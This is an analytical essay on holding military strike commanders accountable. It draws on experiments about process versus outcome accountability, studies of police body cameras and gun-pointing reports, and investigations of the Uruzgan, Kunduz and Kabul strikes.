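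Most of these studies compare process accountability only with outcome accountability, so they cannot show whether one helps or the other harms. Hoffmann and colleagues also included people who did not have to justify anything. Participants learned to judge how poisonous invented bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. In 20 of 250 practice rounds, chosen at random, some participants had to explain their judgment well enough for another person to reproduce it. They ran a complex version of the task with 144 people and a simple one with 110. Explaining did not improve accuracy in either version, and only made people slightly less confident just afterwards.

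Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that outcome accountability may worsen people's judgment, which would make process accountability look better by comparison. Their experiments can't quite settle this, because the researchers paid everyone for accuracy and so held everyone partly accountable for results. They also graded the written explanations and found that people who gave better reasons did not judge the bugs noticeably better. Even if Averill's "Reason for approval" is well argued, a reviewer may learn little from it about whether the colonel can identify a launcher.

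Other findings have held up less well when repeated. In 1992 Simonson and Staw reported that people were less likely to keep investing in a failing choice when they answered for their strategy, and more likely when they answered for results. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this, which failed although the second of its two experiments put more pressure on participants than the original had. Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, found no effect of either kind of accountability on people's exaggerated dislike of losses. They then closely repeated the study that had first reported a benefit, with almost twice as many people, and again found no effect. Asking about procedure may therefore do little to make an officer reconsider after a week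 of calling a house a command post.

Researchers have also suggested that outcome accountability harms judgment by causing stress. Sluga knew of only one study that had measured stress under both outcome and process accountability, and it found similar levels.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Patil and colleagues have two doubts about the experiments that favour process accountability. The first is that most participants did not know what their evaluator considered good procedure, much like Tetlock's students facing a stranger. Real organisations usually write the procedure down, so Averill knows what the form requires and can satisfy it without thinking very hard. The second is that process accountability may make decisions worse if the form is badly designed. Sluga cites an experiment in which people answering for results did better because the procedure prescribed to the others did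 not suit the task.

Their other doubt is that some of the apparent benefit of process accountability may come from being treated as competent. People who had to explain their process usually expected an interview, which suggests that somebody values their opinion, while people who answered for results often got only a score or a bonus. Patil and colleagues note that even the wording of a request can matter, since "justify your views" sounds like a prosecution and "help us to understand" does not. A strike reviewer could try the politer wording without giving anything up.

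### Ten months of forecasting

A forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped to run from August 2014 to June 2015 gives a better idea of what happens over time. It was sponsored by the research arm of the American intelligence agencies and involved 1,850 people and 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Participants gave probabilities, could write down their reasons and could update their forecasts until the answer was known.

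The researchers trained most participants in good forecasting habits, such as checking how often similar events had happened before. They then randomly assigned these people to answer for accuracy alone, for process alone, or for both equally. Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, including how often people updated their forecasts and followed links to news stories. The other half came from other trained forecasters, who rated participants' written reasons.

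The researchers scored accuracy from 0 (perfect) to 2. When they averaged each group's forecasts, people answering for accuracy scored 0.28, those answering for both scored 0.30, and those answering for process scored 0.33. The lead over the process group grew during the tournament, probably because people judged on accuracy learned more from their mistakes. The differences between individuals were much smaller, and people answering for both did about as well as those answering for accuracy. A group with no accountability scored 0.41, but it had joined by a different route and received no training, so the comparison is weak.

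The one clear benefit of process accountability was more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of the explanations they saw from the process group, 9.9% from the mixed group and 8.2% from the accuracy group. About 85% of these changes were improvements, whichever group wrote the explanation. In a strike cell, where an analyst has to convince a colonel, this persuasiveness could be worth a small loss of accuracy.

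In every group, forecasters who reported using the recommended methods more were more accurate. Yet those rewarded only for good process did slightly worse than the others. Some may have learned to show the signs of careful thought without thinking more carefully. Checklists carry the same risk, because a habit that has long gone along with good judgment can become a less useful measure of it once people know that it counts.

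Forecasters had many chances to learn, though. Every question had a definite answer, and those judged on accuracy received new scores about three times a month. A commander, by contrast, may never find out who was inside a building.

Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, pooled nine experiments, including this tournament and the phone task, and found no overall difference between the two kinds of accountability. When they divided the experiments by task complexity, outcome accountability led to better performance in complex tasks, by about half a standard deviation, and process accountability led to better performance in simple ones, by about one standard deviation.

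This fits the idea that complex tasks need something other than careful explanation, but the analysis is shaky. Results varied greatly even among tasks of similar difficulty. The two doctoral candidates in nursing who rated the difficulty gave predicting phone popularity the same score as forecasting world events. The list of experiments gives the same group sizes, 207 and 215, for two unrelated studies, which looks like a copying error. Its entries add up to 1,362 participants, but the stated total is 1,080.

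### Two commanders and a hundred strikes each

Suppose Averill identifies the target correctly in 95% of approved strikes, and Colonel Lindqvist, also hypothetical, does so in 90%. If each approves 100 strikes of similar difficulty, Averill will make five mistakes on average and Lindqvist ten, so the force has good reason to want to know which of them is more accurate.

Chance affects both totals. Averill's will typically vary by about two in either direction and Lindqvist's by about three. If each strike is independent of the others, a reviewer who simply counts mistakes will get these results, rounded to the nearest per cent:

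| What the reviewer can count | Averill has fewer known mistakes | They tie | Lindqvist has fewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 strikes each, every mistake discovered | 89% | 4% | 7% |
| 100 strikes each, one mistake in five discovered | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| 10 strikes each, every mistake discovered | 48% | 35% | 18% |

Counting mistakes works fairly well over 100 strikes if the force knows about every mistake, but it rarely does. If it discovers only one in five, Lindqvist looks at least as good as Averill nearly 40% of the time. After ten strikes each, Averill's record is slightly more likely than not to look no better than Lindqvist's.

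The reviewer also does not know the true rates, so five mistakes against ten could mean that the two colonels are equally good and one was unlucky. Two commanders who were both right 92.5% of the time would differ by five or more mistakes in about 23% of such comparisons. The force would need roughly 435 strikes from each colonel to have an 80% chance of detecting the real difference by the usual statistical standard. By then Lindqvist would, on average, have approved more than 40 strikes on wrong targets.

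Punishing whoever approved the latest bad strike would be even cruder. Averill is the better commander but will still make a third of the two colonels' mistakes, and would be blamed for each of them.

This assumes that Averill and Lindqvist get equally difficult targets. If the general trusts Averill more and assigns Averill the trucks on the move and Lindqvist the warehouses, Averill could easily end up with the worse record. More data would not fix that unless the reviewer also knew how hard each target was.

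A checklist could fail to show the difference. On a ten-item form that includes the age of the imagery and whether someone checked the no-strike list, both colonels could complete every item for 100 strikes and score 1,000 out of 1,000. Lindqvist would see "fourteen months" and approve the strike, while Averill would ask for a new picture. If Averill, busy with the new pictures, left two boxes blank on each of ten urgent strikes, Averill's score would fall to 980 and Lindqvist would rank higher.

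A reviewer could learn more by checking what each colonel did when the imagery was old. Suppose Averill requested a new picture in 80% of such cases and Lindqvist in 30%. About 20 of these files from each would usually be enough to reveal the difference, because every file shows whether the colonel requested a new picture, while few contain a known mistake. Somebody would still have to establish that new pictures prevent mistakes, or the reviewer may be rewarding a habit that doesn't reduce them.

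### Reviewers who know how it ended

Process accountability also needs a reviewer who can judge a decision separately from its result, and people are bad at that. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated a 1988 experiment of only 20 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Participants again rated the same decision as better when it turned out well, including those who said that outcomes should not count.

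A written explanation may not protect the decision-maker. In an accounting experiment, 89 experienced auditors evaluated a junior colleague who had become suspicious of a client's figures and spent extra time checking them. They judged the colleague more favourably when the checks uncovered an error than when the checks found nothing. Documenting the reason for the extra work did not remove the difference. An officer who delays a strike to get a new picture, finds an empty building and loses the launcher could also be judged less favourably, even if the log gives a sensible reason for the delay.

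The obvious remedy is to hide the result by giving reviewers a mixture of good and bad strikes, with each file and video ending when the weapon is released. They would see the two small figures, the three minutes of watching and the old image, but not the bodies. This would not work for a strike like the one at Minab, which every reviewer would recognise from the news.

### A mixture for decisions that nobody can reverse

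Most commanders approve too few strikes for their known mistakes to be good evidence of their judgment, and the force often learns little about what it hit. Individual commanders should therefore answer mainly for the process they followed in real strikes. Their reviewer should pick files at random, assess them without knowing the results, and ask open questions.

The force would still need results to find out whether its procedures work. One colonel would take a long time to approve 435 strikes, but a force can carry out that many in a day, as one did in the Iran campaign. By pooling investigated strikes from many commanders, analysts could test whether mistakes are more common when imagery is old or approvals are hurried, and change the form accordingly. They would have to investigate a random sample, because strikes that make the news are not typical.

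Officers could answer individually for results in exercises, where the designers know which targets are false. Exercises could provide many cases and quick feedback, as the forecasting tournament did, and nobody would die from a wrong answer. Evidence from business gives some support for holding people accountable for both procedure and results. In a meta-analysis of 120 samples, Rijsdijk and co-authors found that controls on results and controls on behaviour each generally improved performance, and that they complemented each other.

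Critics may object that under this arrangement a commander could kill civilians repeatedly and keep the job by giving good answers. A bad result should still start an investigation, and recklessness should still bring punishment, as it does under the "just culture" that aviation and medicine try to follow. Several known mistakes should also lead reviewers to read all of a commander's files, or to suspend the commander's authority while they do. The force would use results to decide what to investigate, which requires much weaker evidence than deciding whom to punish.

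The case against ranking commanders by results is fairly strong, because it follows from arithmetic as long as mistakes are rare and hard to discover. There is also good evidence that knowing the result biases reviewers. It is much less certain that answering for process would make officers better at identifying targets. The laboratory advantage is small and seems to disappear in complex tasks, and the longest experiment slightly favoured answering for results. None of these studies involved decisions about whether to kill. A force that tried this mixture would need to keep checking whether the officers who satisfy its reviewers also spot the false targets in exercises.

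## What recording requirements did to police use of force

Many police officers now wear cameras when deciding whether to kill, and some must also file a report each time they point a gun at someone. Police forces introduced these requirements at different times, and a few assigned cameras to officers at random, so researchers can compare officers who worked under the requirements with officers who did not. No similar comparison seems to exist for air strikes.

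### The trials in Rialto and Washington

Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2014), in *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force*, reported what was probably the first randomised trial of body cameras, which they ran for a year in Rialto, California. Each week they randomly chose the patrol shifts on which officers would wear cameras. Officers used force in 8 incidents over 489 shifts with cameras and in 17 over 499 shifts without. The rate with cameras was about half the rate without, but 25 incidents are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from slightly less force without cameras to nearly five times as much.

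The same 54 officers worked shifts with and without cameras, which makes the result harder to interpret. Force fell on both, from 67 incidents overall in the previous year to 25, and Ariel and colleagues suspect that officers carried their restraint over to the shifts without cameras. Officers might also have reported less of the force they used, or something else might have changed in Rialto that year. Farrar worked for the police department, and Taser, which made the cameras, collaborated on the trial.

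In Washington, DC, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock assigned cameras to officers instead of shifts (*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*). They compared 1,189 officers with cameras to 1,035 without over about seven months. Officers with cameras used force slightly more often, by an estimated 74 incidents a year per 1,000 officers. The standard error was 87, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 97 fewer incidents to 245 more. Complaints from the public did not change measurably either.

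Officers with cameras did use them, uploading about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the other officers. About a third of calls brought officers from both groups together, so restraint could have spread between the groups, as it may have in Rialto. But then force should have fallen in both groups once the cameras arrived, and it fell in neither. Body cameras made no difference even at night, when fewer bystanders and security cameras are filming.

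Officers in both groups already had to report their own uses of force, so the Washington trial tested what video adds when officers already expect to account for force in writing. It seems to have added very little.

### Who controls the switch

Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020), in *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, pooled 30 studies from before October 2019. On average, officers with cameras used 6.8% less force, with a confidence interval from 19.5% less to 7.9% more. Complaints fell by 16.6%, perhaps because officers behaved better or because people were more hesitant to complain when a video existed.

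Results varied a good deal from place to place, perhaps partly because of differences in how freely officers can turn their cameras off. Lum and colleagues found signs that cameras reduce force more where departments restrict that choice, and Ariel (2016) and other researchers linked increases in force across a set of ten trials to officers' discretion over recording. Chicago Policy Review's *How body cameras may result in a more proactive and community-engaged police force* (2018) reports that in one study in Hallandale Beach, Florida, where cameras were compulsory for participating officers, activation fell from 82% in the first quarter to 55% in the last. But discretion and force can be correlated without one causing the other. Officers who expect a fight may be more likely to leave their cameras off, and departments with strict camera rules may supervise everything more strictly.

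Trials have not measured police killings because such killings are too rare in any one department. *Facilitating police reform* (Kim, 2025) followed 593 American police agencies as they adopted cameras. Killings fell in places where police had previously killed more people and in agencies with strict rules about switching the camera on. They did not measurably change elsewhere.

This design is weaker than a trial because agencies chose when to buy cameras. ICPSR's *Evaluating how Black Lives Matter protests influenced police behavior* describes research by Campbell, who found that protests led more agencies to get cameras and that police killings fell by 10 to 15% in cities with early protests. Protests might therefore have led a department both to buy cameras and to become more restrained.

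### Always on, with a supervisor watching

The largest effects come from Brazil. *Body-Worn Cameras and Racial Disparities in Police Violence* (Fagundes, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studied the military police who patrol São Paulo. From June 2021 the force gave cameras to whole units in stages. Officers had to keep them on for the entire shift, and supervisors had to review their subordinates' footage regularly. The paper compared precincts that had cameras with those still waiting for them and estimated that killings fell by 51.8%, from about 2.3 a year in each precinct to 1.1. The fall was entirely in killings of Black people.

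Headquarters gave the first cameras to units with more killings. Killings in some of those units might have fallen anyway, although the gap between them and the other units had been widening slightly beforehand. When the researchers counted deaths by month instead of in two-month blocks, the estimated fall shrank to 36% and was no longer statistically significant under their preferred method. However, this result depends less than most on what officers choose to write down, because a death is much harder to leave out of a report than a shove.

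Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues, in *De-escalation technology*, ran a randomised trial in another Brazilian state, Santa Catarina, and found 61.2% less force on dispatches with cameras. They argue that earlier trials missed such effects by using coarser comparisons, and they found a weaker effect in their own data when they copied those designs. But Barbosa's (2021) registration of the trial describes 450 officers and about three months, perhaps too little time for anyone to get used to the camera. According to Fagundes and colleagues, the drop also came from incidents that had looked low-risk beforehand, and a decision to kill is not a low-risk incident.

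Police killings in São Paulo later rose again. Omega Research Foundation's *Brazil* (2025) links the rise to waning political will and to weaker institutions around the cameras. Politicians who lose interest in cameras may also want more aggressive policing, so the rise doesn't prove that officers stopped worrying about review. But it suggests that a force can't count on the benefit lasting once cameras are installed.

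### A report for every pointed gun

In 2013, 96.4% of American police agencies required a report when an officer used a firearm, according to *Progress toward national estimates of police use of force*. Only about 46% required one when an officer drew a gun and did not fire. Jennings and Rubado (2017), in *Preventing the Use of Deadly Force*, analyzed 5,141 shootings by more than 1,100 departments between 2000 and 2015. They found significantly lower rates of fatal police shootings in agencies that required a report when an officer drew a gun without firing. Writing for Good Authority, they estimate that at least 40 fewer people would have died if the ten departments with the highest death rates had adopted this rule.

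Jennings and Rubado acknowledge that this does not establish cause. Careful departments may be more likely to adopt the rule, as the researchers' interviews with police officials suggested. A randomized trial would guard against this by assigning the rule to departments by chance. The researchers also knew which agencies had the rule in 2013 but counted deaths from 2000 onwards, so some agencies may have adopted it after many of the deaths in their totals. Finally, they tested several policies and found a significant association only for this one, and testing several makes it a little more likely that such a result is due to chance.

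*Can police shootings be reduced by requiring officers to document...* (Shjarback, White and Bishopp, 2021) studied a single department, Dallas, which began requiring officers to report pointing a gun at someone in January 2013. *Why txlege should add point and report* (2021), a post on the Texas criminal justice blog Grits for Breakfast, reprints the paper's summary. Dallas police averaged 15.3 shootings a year in the ten years before the rule and 13.0 in the six years after it. Among shootings involving a real or imagined gun, the share in which an officer mistook something like a phone for a gun fell more sharply, from 18% to 4%.

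But 13 shootings a year for six years is only 78, so 4% is at most three cases. If shootings occur independently, chance alone would produce a gap as large as that from 15.3 to 13.0 about a quarter of the time. The researchers' statistical case rests on a gradual decline that began in late 2015, nearly three years after the rule. New habits may take time to spread, but a lot else can change in a police department in three years. Departments also tend to change several things at once. In *Do policy and training changes influence patterns of police use of force?*, for example, Rockwell, Bishopp and Orrick (2020) studied a new force policy introduced alongside de-escalation training, which makes it hard to credit either one.

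### Filming an officer and making the officer write

Officers under a pointing rule know that drawing a gun will mean paperwork, while a running camera gives them nothing extra to do afterward. Jennings and Rubado suggest that the prospect of paperwork makes officers hesitate, and that the rule also shows them their department takes unnecessary force seriously. Shjarback and colleagues add that officers who draw less readily may have more time to tell a phone from a gun. Nix (2020), in *On the challenges associated with the study of police use of deadly force*, also wants officers to slow down before they reach a split-second decision, and quotes the criminologist Lawrence Sherman's complaint that people look only at the moment an officer pulls the trigger.

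If they are right, the report reduces shootings by making a risky early step slightly more inconvenient. Officers could write dull, identical reports, reason no better than before, and still shoot fewer people. This differs from the effect on Tetlock's students, who reasoned better when they expected to justify themselves.

The reports also help researchers identify what predicts a shooting, which requires records of occasions when officers drew a gun and did not fire. In *What Factors Influence an Officer's Decision to Shoot?*, Wheeler, Phillips and colleagues compared 207 Dallas shootings with 1,702 such occasions. The best predictors of a shooting were whether the suspect was armed and whether an officer had been injured.

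None of these studies compares cameras with written reports in the same department. Rules that require officers to report pointing a gun may look more effective than cameras partly because nobody has tested them as rigorously as the Washington trial tested cameras.

### Whether officers became too slow

Some researchers worry that officers on camera become so self-conscious that they lose control of a dangerous situation. In the studies Lum and colleagues pooled, assaults on officers and resistance to them were 15.9% higher with cameras. The confidence interval ran from 4.9% lower to 41.3% higher, so the result is compatible with either no change or a serious problem.

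Rules that require officers to report pointing a gun look safer. Jennings and Rubado found no link between such a rule and the rate at which officers were killed, and in Dallas officers' injuries declined slightly. But officers are seldom killed, so a study could easily miss a small increase in deaths, and neither study counted bystanders whom an officer was too slow to protect.

Officers can also protect themselves by avoiding encounters. Fagundes and colleagues connect this concern with a camera trial by Magaloni, Melo and Robles (2023), who tracked 857 officers in a Rio de Janeiro favela where police use militaristic tactics. In São Paulo, arrests held steady and police recorded 12.6% more incidents. Police reports of domestic violence roughly doubled, possibly because officers feared being accused of ignoring it, and the extra reporting probably benefited victims. Kim found no significant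 change in arrests or crime. The protest cities in Campbell's research had fewer arrests for property crime and a reported 11.5% rise in homicides, but protests change much more than what police record.

### From the street to the strike cell

A camera might reduce force by deterring officers or by calming the people they meet, which Koslicki, Willits and Simckes (2023) call the deterrence effect and the civilising effect. Only deterrence could work in a drone strike, because the people targeted don't know they are being filmed, and behaving calmly would not protect them. The crew are also too far away to be in danger, so unless they are protecting troops on the ground, they have less reason than a patrol officer to fire early. A police rule that works by slowing down frightened officers may therefore have less effect in a strike cell.

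The pointing rule is harder to apply to a strike cell, where several people share the work, than to a patrol officer who both draws the gun and writes the report. The nearest equivalent to pointing a gun is probably the request at 14:21, when everyone could still drop the idea without embarrassment. If the crew had to write a sentence or two at that point, the force would also have a record of the strikes Averill refused. It could compare these with the strikes that were approved, much as Wheeler and colleagues compared incidents in which police drew their guns but didn't fire with shootings. However, crews might avoid the extra work by calling the strike self-defence, a label that some strike cells have already been accused of misusing.

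Secrecy and the rarity of review are bigger obstacles. Bystanders film the police, and people who think an officer has mistreated them can complain, but the family of someone killed in a strike may not know which country's aircraft did it. São Paulo's supervisors had to watch footage whether or not anything had gone wrong, while a strike video may stay unopened until a scandal. A strike cell already keeps video, voice recordings and chat logs. In this respect it resembles Washington, where officers were already reporting their use of force, more than a police force recording itself for the first time. Adding another log would probably change little, but assigning someone to review the existing records every week might change more, especially in a unit with a bad history, since that is where Kim found that cameras made a difference.

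## What the recordings showed at Uruzgan, Kunduz and Kabul

Air strike crews and command posts were recording themselves long before most police officers wore cameras. Three American strikes that killed civilians in Afghanistan, in Uruzgan in 2010, Kunduz in 2015 and Kabul in 2021, give some idea of what that recording achieves, because investigators later reviewed the material and part of it became public. The people involved knew that their video and much of what they said would be kept on file.

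### Uruzgan, February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, American special forces flew to the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province, to look for insurgents. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020), part of a long essay by the geographer Derek Gregory, puts their take-off at 2:45. A gunship soon began tracking two vehicles a few miles from the village, and a third joined them later. The vehicles carried more than 30 civilians. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, these included students, shopkeepers going to buy stock, men hoping for work in Iran and people with medical appointments.

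The soldiers' commander, an Army captain, held engagement authority but could not see the convoy. He relied on a controller who spoke to the aircraft for him. At 5:34 the gunship left and a Predator drone took over. HuffPost's *Kill Chain* places the drone's pilot, camera operator and mission intelligence coordinator in Nevada. In Florida, analysts called screeners watched the same video and typed messages to the crew. The screeners' unit doubled up every position that night, but Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* points out that extra analysts could not widen the camera's narrow view.

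At 5:38 the screeners reported children. The coordinator read the message aloud and added that he hadn't seen two children. The pilot then told the controller about a "possible rifle" in one vehicle and "two possible children" in another. Geographical Imaginations suggests that the pilot added the second "possible" himself. The pilot later told investigators that he used the word when a screener reported something and the crew was unsure. The camera operator kept grumbling that he doubted the report. The controller acknowledged the pilot's message and repeated the captain's plan to let the convoy come closer until attack helicopters were ready and then destroy all of it.

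At 6:15 the convoy stopped about three and a half miles from the soldiers, and the pilot reported 18 people getting out and dispersing, according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*. When the convoy later drove away from the soldiers, the captain took this as a flanking manoeuvre and ordered the strike. The helicopter crews had arrived late. In the account reprinted in Dead Wild Roses' *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015), they heard only that there were 21 "military-aged males" and at least three positively identified weapons, and that they were clear to engage, with no mention of adolescents or children.

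Over about three hours, the crew's account changed from a possible rifle to three definite weapons, and it no longer included the possible children. Watching for so long may have given the crew grounds to be surer about the weapons, but it is harder to think of a good reason for leaving out the children.

The helicopters hit two SUVs and a pickup with missiles and rockets, and stopped when a crew noticed brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured. Survivors counted 23 dead, according to Swanson, while the Los Angeles Times (2011) reported at least 15.

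Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, put most of the blame on the Predator crew and two command posts. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) quotes McHale as calling the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". He found that they ignored or downplayed anything inconsistent with an attacking force. The command posts failed to analyse what the crew sent, then waited 12 hours to report that civilians had probably died. McHale credited the captain with "tactical patience" and found that the crew had led him to believe the vehicles held only armed insurgents.

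The transcript complicates that last finding, because the controller had heard the words "two possible children". A later Los Angeles Times article, *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*, states that both the pilot and the captain disregarded the analysts' warnings. The transcript can't settle this because it covers only the radio and the cockpit, not anything the controller told the captain in person.

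In the same conversations, the crew and their colleagues spent hours establishing that the people were military-aged males and that the driving counted as tactical manoeuvring, which would make the attack lawful. Holder argues more broadly that this concern with compliance kept them from examining the scene in any other way, and that they tried to explain away the possible women and children. The exchange at 5:38 fits this reading, but it also fits a simpler one, in which the crew wanted to strike and used the legal vocabulary it had.

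General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the forces in Afghanistan, formally reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and admonished two junior ones. The announcement did not say whether the captain was among the six. McChrystal also asked the Air Force to investigate the drone crew. The military released a redacted report in May 2010. The Los Angeles Times published the transcript the following April, after a freedom of information request, as *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011).

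### Kunduz, October 2015

In late September 2015 the Taliban captured the northern city of Kunduz. American and Afghan special forces fought their way back in and held the police chief's compound. They had expected to stay a day, but by the night of 2 October they had been fighting for almost four days with little rest.

The charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), also called Doctors Without Borders, ran a trauma hospital in Kunduz. MSF staff had sent its coordinates to several commands, and at least 35 people received them by email. The hospital had been on the military's no-strike list for nearly a year. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) traces, almost minute by minute, how a gunship came to attack the hospital.

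The AC-130 gunship took off 69 minutes early, without a briefing or any chart of protected sites. Headquarters had emailed the hospital's location to the aircraft, but a data link failed and the email never arrived. Nobody checked whether it had arrived, and nobody read the location out over the radio, which still worked. The failed link also kept headquarters from watching the gunship's video. The troops on the ground couldn't watch it either, because they were short of batteries.

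Afghan special forces planned to seize an Afghan intelligence service compound that they believed the Taliban held. The American ground force commander got its coordinates and description from Afghan partners through an interpreter. Neither he nor his controller could see the compound, and they did not tell the gunship's crew this.

The misidentification began when the crew entered the coordinates and the camera pointed at an empty field. A threat from the ground had pushed the gunship to a position where its sensors were less accurate. The crew searched nearby and found a large compound about 300 metres away, which was the hospital. The navigator asked whether this was the objective, and the controller said yes about 15 seconds later. When the navigator reported nine people there, the controller replied that the Taliban controlled the compound and that the nine were therefore hostile.

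The gunship then moved overhead, and the camera operator tried the coordinates again. This time the camera pointed at the real target, a different compound, which looked to him like a county prison. He said he wanted to be "100% sure that this is the correct compound" before the crew declared anyone hostile. The navigator answered "Copy", and told the controller only that the coordinates had led to an open field.

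The navigator asked for a better description instead. The controller described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The hospital had a covered gate to the north, while the real target had its vehicle gate to the south. The crew discussed whether a covered gate counts as an arched one, then settled on the hospital. One of them later wrote that they had known "with 100% certainty" that they were looking at the objective.

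They were much less certain about what the commander wanted. When the controller spoke of "softening the target", one of them asked whether that meant shooting. The navigator, also unsure, asked and was told to destroy anything that might impede the Afghan force. The camera operator called this "very vague" and said they would stay neutral for now.

A few minutes after two in the morning, the controller radioed that the commander wanted the targets struck, and read out the commander's initials. This was an almost pure example of named sign-off. The navigator asked which rules of engagement applied, and the controller cited self-defence, which can include defending partner forces. The navigator then asked which building to hit and whether it was the T-shaped one. The controller had never seen the building but said that it was. Starting at 2:08, the gunship fired 211 rounds into the hospital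 and the people around it over half an hour.

One minute before firing, the gunship's crew radioed the target's coordinates to their headquarters, but nobody there acknowledged or plotted them. At 2:19 an MSF representative telephoned the special operations headquarters to say that the hospital was under attack. The operations centre then asked the gunship to confirm that it had not affected the "Kunduz Trauma Center to the south". The crew replied that all their fire had landed in and around the T-shaped building. Neither side realised they were discussing the same place. An officer finally matched the location on a map, and the order to stop reached the gunship at 2:38. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's report gives both 2:25 and 2:33 as the time when headquarters understood that the target was the hospital.

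The commander told investigators he believed the Afghan convoy was under fire near its objective. Tracking data and the gunship's video placed the convoy about nine kilometres away, driving past the airfield, and the video showed nobody attacking it. The investigators called his account "internally inconsistent, implausible, and contradicted" by other sources. They also found that he had no authority for what he ordered. He could approve fire to protect troops from a threat, but only the general commanding the whole mission could approve an attack to clear the way for an assault.

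Investigators counted 30 dead and 37 wounded. MSF later raised the death toll to 42, including 14 of its staff. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* lists penalties for 16 people, including suspension, removal from command, letters of reprimand and retraining. Boards reviewed whether three of the aircrew should keep their flight certification. One of the 16 was a two-star general, according to PBS's *Punishments but no criminal charges in U.S. attack on hospital* (2016), and nobody faced a court martial. The command accepted that some of them had broken the law of war but did not consider this a war crime, because they had not meant to hit a hospital.

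In December 2015, Central Command refused the Associated Press's request for the report on the Kunduz hospital attack (PBS, *More than 12 punished for mistaken Afghan hospital attack*). It published a redacted version in April 2016, with the commander's initials blacked out. Doctors Without Borders (2016) had a two-hour briefing the day before publication and first saw the report when it was made public.

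### Kabul, August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. Intelligence then warned of another attack. The Dallas Express reports that American personnel had been told to look for a white Toyota Corolla.

On 29 August they found one and followed it for eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The people watching interpreted his movements as preparation for a bombing. He eventually reached a courtyard in a residential area, which drone operators watched for four or five minutes, according to ABC13's *US military admits it killed 10 civilians, targeted wrong vehicle*. A drone then launched a Hellfire missile, killing Ahmadi, two other men and seven children. CIVIC (2021), an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, gives the names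 and ages of the dead, who included a two-year-old.

For more than two weeks the Pentagon maintained that the strike had killed at least one member of the Islamic State's Afghan branch. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it a "righteous strike". On 17 September General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, admitted that all the dead were civilians. By then The New York Times, The Washington Post and CNN had each published investigations (Gnych and Purkiss, 2021).

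Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved. In the published summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (U.S. Air Force, 2021), Said found no breach of the law and concluded that the people who carried out the strike had sincerely believed they faced an imminent threat. He attributed the deaths to errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for existing beliefs.

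The Kabul recording mattered most for the last two minutes before the launch. KTVZ's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* quotes Said as saying that a child was apparent in the footage about two minutes before the launch, though the strike cell had not seen the child at the time. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* quotes him as insisting that the child was "100 percent not obvious" and that a viewer would have to be seriously looking for one.

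That works as a defence, because a reviewer who knows that children died will search every frame for them. It also raises the question of whether anyone in the strike cell had the job of looking for them. Said recommended reviewing how crews check for civilians before a strike, so he apparently didn't think the existing checks were good enough. According to Euronews' *Pentagon watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021), better communication might have raised more doubts but perhaps would not have prevented the strike.

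The public summary does not identify who held engagement authority or describe what that person had heard. According to Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*, Said called discipline "commander business" and left it to the chain of command. McKenzie publicly accepted full responsibility. In December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin followed his commanders' advice and punished no one, which fits Thompson's observation that leaders who take responsibility rarely suffer for it.

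Said's full report is classified. The New York Times sued for the report of a separate Central Command investigation and obtained an incomplete, redacted copy. Based on that copy, the newspaper reported that military analysts had concluded within about three hours that the strike had killed at least three children. Milley called the strike righteous a few days later.

### Doubts that went no further

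In all three cases, a sign of the mistake was on record before anyone fired.

| Strike | The sign | How long before the attack | Who did not learn of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uruzgan | Screeners report children | About three hours | Helicopter crews; perhaps the captain |
| Kunduz | Camera operator finds the real target | About half an hour | Ground force commander and headquarters |
| Kabul | A child appears on the video | Two minutes | The strike cell |

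Only the Kabul strike fits the excuse that there was no time. At Kunduz the gunship had recently refuelled, no friendly troops near the target were in danger, and the crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes before firing. The recording of the camera operator's words was very useful to investigators, but the people on the ground needed to hear them at the time. Similarly, the doubt typed by Averill's invented analyst protects nobody if the person approving the strike doesn't read it.

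The published material doesn't show anyone holding fire because of the recording. Only the helicopter crew at Uruzgan stopped of their own accord, and they did so because of what they saw through their windows. The Predator crew complained about the screeners with the recorder running. They had probably stopped thinking about it, as people do with equipment that runs on every mission. A crew member might still have kept quiet about something, or looked twice, because of the recording, but a transcript would not show it.

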